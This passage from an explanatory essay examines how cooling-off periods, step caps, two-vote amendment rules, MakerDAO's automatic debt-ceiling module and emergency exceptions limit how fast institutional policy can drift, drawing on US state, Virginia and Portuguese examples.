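However, getting used to a change isn't always a mistake. Airline passengers who prefer smoke-free cabins have tried both kinds, unlike a young fisher who has seen only the depleted sea. Reviewers' approval is therefore better evidence when they or people they consult have lived under both policies, or when they can visit a place that kept the old one.

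The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a further check, the *reversal test*, in 2006. Suppose a city has gone from 100 street cameras to 1,000, and its reviewers refuse to return to 100. They should then consider whether they would accept 2,000. If they reject that too, they need to explain why the present number is about right. They may have a good reason, such as the cost of removing cameras that the police now rely on. If they can't give one, they may prefer 1,000 cameras only because they are used to that number.

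## Cooling-off periods and speed limits on change

A *cooling-off period* is a compulsory wait between one policy change and the next, or between a proposal and its adoption. It is easy to enforce because it only requires checking dates, whereas budgets and reviews work only if somebody measures the change. However, it limits how fast policy can move, not how far.

### How fast capped steps can go

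If each step can move policy by at most e, and at least a time w must pass between steps, then over a long series policy can move no faster than e/w. Covering a distance D takes at least D/e steps, or a time of about Dw/e. A harmful trend that goes unnoticed for a time T can move policy by about eT/w. These figures can be off by one step, because the first step may not have to wait.

The table uses a cap of 2% of the distance between the two most different policies available.

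| Wait between steps | Top speed | Time to move halfway across the range | Drift if nobody notices for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% a day | 25 days | The whole range, within 50 days |
| One month | 24% a year | 25 months | 48% |
| One year | 2% a year | 25 years | 4% |

The same cap on the size of each change is almost useless if the wait between changes is a day and very strict if it is a year. Ethereum's gas limit, for example, could double in a few hours even though each block can change it by less than 0.1%, because blocks are only 12 seconds apart.

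An institution can also allow the same 24% change a year through monthly steps of 2% or a single yearly step of 24%. The yearly step is easier to judge because its effect is about twelve times as large and reviewers have twelve months of figures instead of one. If chance affects each month's figures independently, averaging over a year reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.5, so the effect is roughly 42 times as large relative to the noise. However, a bad yearly step does twelve times as much harm for as long as it lasts.

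### What has to happen during the wait

Even with a speed limit of 2% of the full range per year, policy can move from one end of the range to the other in 50 years. A cooling-off period reduces the total drift only if something that happens during it can stop the series of changes.

Suppose each step must wait before adoption, and the chance that the series stops for good during any one wait is p. On average, (1 − p)/p steps are adopted. If p is 10%, that is nine steps, or 18% of the range at 2% each. If p is 50%, it is one step. Replacing a one-month wait with a one-year wait changes the average distance only if it raises p.

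A longer wait may raise p by giving the effects of the last step time to appear. Suppose a council cuts its bus service, and the damage takes 18 months to show in the employment figures. If the council waits six months between cuts, it can make two more before then, but if it waits two years, it will see the figures before it decides on the second cut.

Opponents also need time to hear about a proposal and find allies, although more time probably helps little after the first few months. Sometimes the proposer loses interest during the wait. A minister who wants a new police power after a riot may no longer want it a year later.

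### Delays, gaps and shared limits

If each change can be no larger than e and the rule requires a gap of w between changes, policy can drift no faster than e/w. A delay before adoption doesn't impose this limit, because any number of proposals can wait at the same time. If every proposal has to wait 30 days and an official files one a day, nothing changes in the first month, and then policy changes daily.

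Suppose a city divides its policies into ten subjects and considers three kinds of 30-day rule.

| Rule | Most changes in the first year, at one filing a day |
|---|---|
| Each proposal waits 30 days before adoption | 335 |
| At least 30 days between changes to the same subject | About 120 |
| At least 30 days between any two changes | About 12 |

The second rule depends on how the city defines a subject. Street cameras, number-plate readers, phone records and face recognition might count as four subjects, but all of them affect privacy. If the city makes one change to each every month, and each change reduces privacy by 2 points, privacy falls by 8 points a month even though every change complies with the rule. In general, k parallel series of changes in the same direction can move policy at k × e/w. A proposer who wants to go faster can ask the city to divide a subject in two.

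A shared limit closes this gap but encourages people to combine proposals. Greece's constitution forbids a new revision until five years after the last one, whatever the subject, and the 2001 revision changed dozens of articles at once. A long shared wait may produce larger steps unless the size of each step is also capped, but a cap makes urgent and trivial proposals compete for the same limited space.

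### Two votes with an election between them

Some constitutions require two successive legislatures to approve an amendment. This adds a second vote as well as a delay, and voters can replace legislators before the second vote.

Thirteen US states have such a rule for at least some amendments. According to Ballotpedia's *When legislative party control changes, 81% of constitutional amendments failed in legislatures*, their legislatures approved 132 amendments for the first time between 2010 and 2024, and 47 of these (36%) failed in the next session. The failure rate was 81% (17 of 21) when party control of the legislature had changed in between, compared with 27% when it had not.

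Both groups went through the same kind of wait, so the large difference suggests that the election caused much of it. Part of it may come from the amendments, since a party that expects to lose power may push through more partisan ones. Also, 30 of the 47 failures happened without a change of control. A failure doesn't always show that legislators reconsidered, either. In Pennsylvania, an amendment to help victims of childhood sexual abuse sue had support from both parties, but it failed in the 2023–2024 session because Republicans wanted to pass it together with other amendments and Democrats wanted to pass it alone.

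An election between the two legislative votes can act as a check only if voters know about the first vote in time. In 2025, Democrats in Virginia's legislature wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts in response to Republican redistricting elsewhere. Ballotpedia reports that they first approved the necessary amendment on 31 October, six weeks into early voting. The legislature approved it again after the election, and the public narrowly approved it in April 2026.

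On 8 May the Virginia Supreme Court voided the result by four votes to three, holding that the legislature's first vote had come too late (Lieb, 2026, *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Democrats' redistricting plan, dimming party's midterm hopes*). The dissenting judges objected that state and federal law do not count early voting as part of the "election" (excerpted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). Election day did fall between the two legislative votes, but people who had voted before 31 October could no longer reward or punish anyone for the first one.

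### Do amendment rules affect how often constitutions change?

In *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, Dixon and Holden (2011) compared 41 US states year by year and found that requiring a second vote had no statistically significant effect on how often states amended their constitutions. We might expect a reduction if a second vote stops a third of amendments. Requiring approval from 60% of legislators, rather than a simple majority, was associated with about 0.6 fewer amendments a year, compared with an average of 1.8.

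Several explanations could reconcile these findings. Legislators may approve a doubtful amendment more readily the first time if they know they can stop it later. Failed amendments can also be proposed again. Or the effect may be real but too small to detect in 41 states that differ in many other ways. Those differences clearly matter, because the two-thirds rule is stricter than the 60% rule but was associated with a smaller reduction, about 0.24 amendments a year.

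Dixon and Holden also found that states that limit the number of amendments per year had fewer amendments in total, but the limit had no significant effect on whether a state amended its constitution at all in a given year. These results are compatible because a limit of three, for example, can reduce five amendments to three but still allows a state to pass one.

Comparing countries, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) argue in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitude towards changing the constitution, predicts the number of amendments better than its amendment rules do. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. They even found more frequent amendments in countries that require votes in several parliamentary sessions.

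The political scientist George Tsebelis (2021) disagrees in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, blaming such results on badly chosen variables and unsuitable methods. The measure of culture has an obvious weakness. Countries that replace their constitution often keep the old amendment procedure, so rare amendments under both constitutions may be due to the same strict rules rather than the same attitudes.

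Both sides may be partly right, because a rule sets only an upper limit on how often amendments pass. Strict rules keep amendments rare even when many people want them, while under lenient rules the number depends on politics and habit. India and Spain have about equally flexible rules, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often.

When an institution has a generous speed limit on change, a long record of slow change may show only that nobody has yet tried to go faster. Ethereum's gas limit, for example, has risen slowly because of habit rather than the rule that limits how fast it can change.

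### MakerDAO's debt ceiling

MakerDAO, an online organisation governed by holders of its token, built a waiting time into its software. MakerDAO issues DAI, a digital currency meant to stay worth one US dollar. Users create DAI by borrowing it against other digital assets, which they lock in "vaults" as collateral. If too much DAI depends on one asset and its price collapses, the collateral may no longer cover the loans. MakerDAO therefore sets a *debt ceiling* for each type of vault.

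Members used to vote on every change to a ceiling, and borrowers who reached one had to wait for the next vote. MakerDAO's *MIP27* (2020), which members ratified that November, proposed a module that lets anyone adjust a ceiling within limits set by vote. As the guide *Module DC-IAM* explains, each vault type has three settings:

- the *gap*, which is how far the ceiling may stand above the amount already borrowed
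- the *ttl*, the minimum wait between increases
- the *line*, the highest ceiling the module can set

When somebody triggers the module, it calculates

new ceiling = the smaller of (current debt + gap) and line

The module applies a result higher than the present ceiling only if the wait has expired, but it applies a lower result without that wait.

In December 2020, MakerDAO held a poll on a proposed gap of 5 million DAI, a wait of 12 hours and a maximum of 50 million DAI for a vault type called ETH-B. If nobody has borrowed yet and borrowers use each increase in full as soon as it arrives, the ceiling starts at 5 million and rises by 5 million every 12 hours, reaching 50 million after four and a half days. The table shows what would happen without each setting.

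| Settings | Ceiling after 4.5 days | Ceiling after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 million | 50 million |
| No wait | 50 million, reached almost at once | 50 million |
| No limit on the gap | 50 million, reached in one step | 50 million |
| No maximum | 50 million | 305 million |

Only the maximum limits total borrowing. The gap and the wait together determine how fast borrowing can rise, which gives members time to intervene before it reaches the maximum.

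The limits apply to each vault type separately, so, as with any subject-by-subject rule, increases can add up across types. ETH-A and ETH-B vaults both accept Ether, Ethereum's currency, on different terms, so DAI backed by Ether can grow at the sum of their speeds. If all fourteen vault types listed in the guide had ETH-B's settings, total debt could grow by 140 million DAI a day. MakerDAO also had a global ceiling, but the module's code raises it by the same amount whenever it raises an individual ceiling, so the global ceiling does not slow the parallel increases.

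The maximum holds only until members vote to change it. MakerDAO's *Enable DC-IAM for RWA-007-A (Monetalis Clydesdale), GUSD PSM Parameter Changes* (2022) proposed the module for a vault that financed purchases of US government bonds, with a maximum of 250 million DAI, a gap of 50 million and a wait of one week. Five months later, MakerDAO's *Remove the DC-IAM from MIP65 (RWA007-A)* (2023) proposed removing the module from that vault. That month, members approved a ceiling of 1.25 billion DAI, five times the maximum proposed the previous October. Members may have had good reasons, since interest rates had risen and the bonds paid well. But such votes can also add to cumulative drift, and the module did not limit them.

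MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in 2024. The original proposal is now marked obsolete, but the module survives as "AutoLine", according to Sky's *Security Mechanisms*. Decisions made by vote take effect after a separate delay, which was 48 hours in October 2022. Sky says this delay gives people time to see a coming change and respond. Some functions bypass it, including one that lets members switch off part of the system immediately. ChainSecurity's *Sky*, a security audit with versions from 2025, covers emergency contracts that stop further borrowing from a vault type under AutoLine.

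### Patience, repairs and emergencies

A cooling-off period stops people who act in haste, but not anyone willing to wait. A year between changes may even help someone using salami tactics, because it gives opponents time to get used to each change before the next.

Two-vote rules have the same limit. Nevada's legislature voted in 2013 to repeal the state constitution's ban on same-sex marriage, but the repeal failed after Republicans won control in 2014. According to Ballotpedia, Democrats returned to power and passed it again in 2017 and 2019, and voters approved it in 2020. In March 2022, a Virginia House subcommittee with a new Republican majority blocked amendments on same-sex marriage and on voting rights for people with felony convictions. Voters approved amendments on both subjects in November 2026, each with roughly 60% support (Woods, 2026, *Voter turnout for Virginia constitutional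 amendments transcended partisanship*).

This persistence doesn't necessarily mean the rule failed. In 2006, 57% of Virginia voters approved the marriage ban, but by 2026 the majority had changed its mind. Support that lasts through several elections is better evidence of what people want than a single vote. However, the rule also made couples and former prisoners wait more than four years longer for constitutional protection.

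Waiting also slows repairs. If a mistaken rule costs a town $1 million a month and the council must wait a year to change it, the wait costs $12 million. MakerDAO reduces this problem by applying the wait only to increases, because lowering a ceiling is usually safe. But soon after an increase, a large borrower can exploit this exemption by repaying a loan, lowering the ceiling and borrowing again up to the new limit. Nobody else can then borrow from that vault type until the wait expires. The guide calls this a griefing attack and describes the risk as minimal.

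In most areas of policy, people don't agree on which direction is safe. An institution could instead waive the waiting period for returning to any policy that was in force within, say, the last two years. It could then correct a recent mistake quickly without adopting a policy it hasn't already tried. The waiver wouldn't help if circumstances had changed and the old policy no longer worked.

Emergencies are harder to provide for, because an exception broad enough to cover unexpected events can also be used when it is merely convenient. Portugal's constitution normally requires five years between ordinary revisions, but four-fifths of the members of parliament can allow an extraordinary one sooner. Three of the seven revisions between 1982 and 2005 used this exception. They dealt mainly with European treaties and the International Criminal Court, which had their own timetables but were not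 sudden emergencies. The four-fifths threshold still gave the opposition a say. Four of the thirteen US states with two-vote rules have a similar exception that lets a larger majority send an amendment to voters after one session.

### When proposals arrive faster than people can read them

Even with a fixed waiting period, reviewers have less time for each proposal as more arrive. Three reviewers with a combined 120 working hours a week could spend 60 hours on each proposal if they received two a week. If AI systems helped applicants file 200 a week, the reviewers would have 36 minutes for each.

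A longer wait would not solve this. About 860 proposals would be pending at any time with a 30-day wait, and about 1,700 with a 60-day wait. Reviewers would still have 36 minutes for each proposal, because their weekly hours and the number of new proposals each week would stay the same. Sky's delay helps people respond only if they can find and understand the changes that matter.

A shared limit on adopted changes would keep a large number of proposals from speeding up policy change, but it could lower the quality of what passes. Suppose the institution adopts at most one change a week, choosing the proposal with the highest estimated gain, provided that estimate is at least two points. If every proposal's true gain is zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one point, the highest of two estimates will reach two points about 5% of the time, while the highest of 200 will do so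 about 99% of the time. The institution would have to raise the minimum as the number of proposals grows, or test the winner again with fresh data.

It could also limit submissions, for instance by allowing each applicant one open proposal at a time, although applicants might then file under several names. A more direct rule would start the waiting period only after a reviewer has read the proposal. That protects the quality of review but lets a backlog build up, and someone who floods the queue could delay everyone else's repairs.

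AI systems may also help reviewers read faster. That would shorten the time needed for reading, but not the time needed to see results. A new way of teaching children to read still needs at least a school year before anyone can tell whether it worked, however quickly AI systems drafted and checked it.
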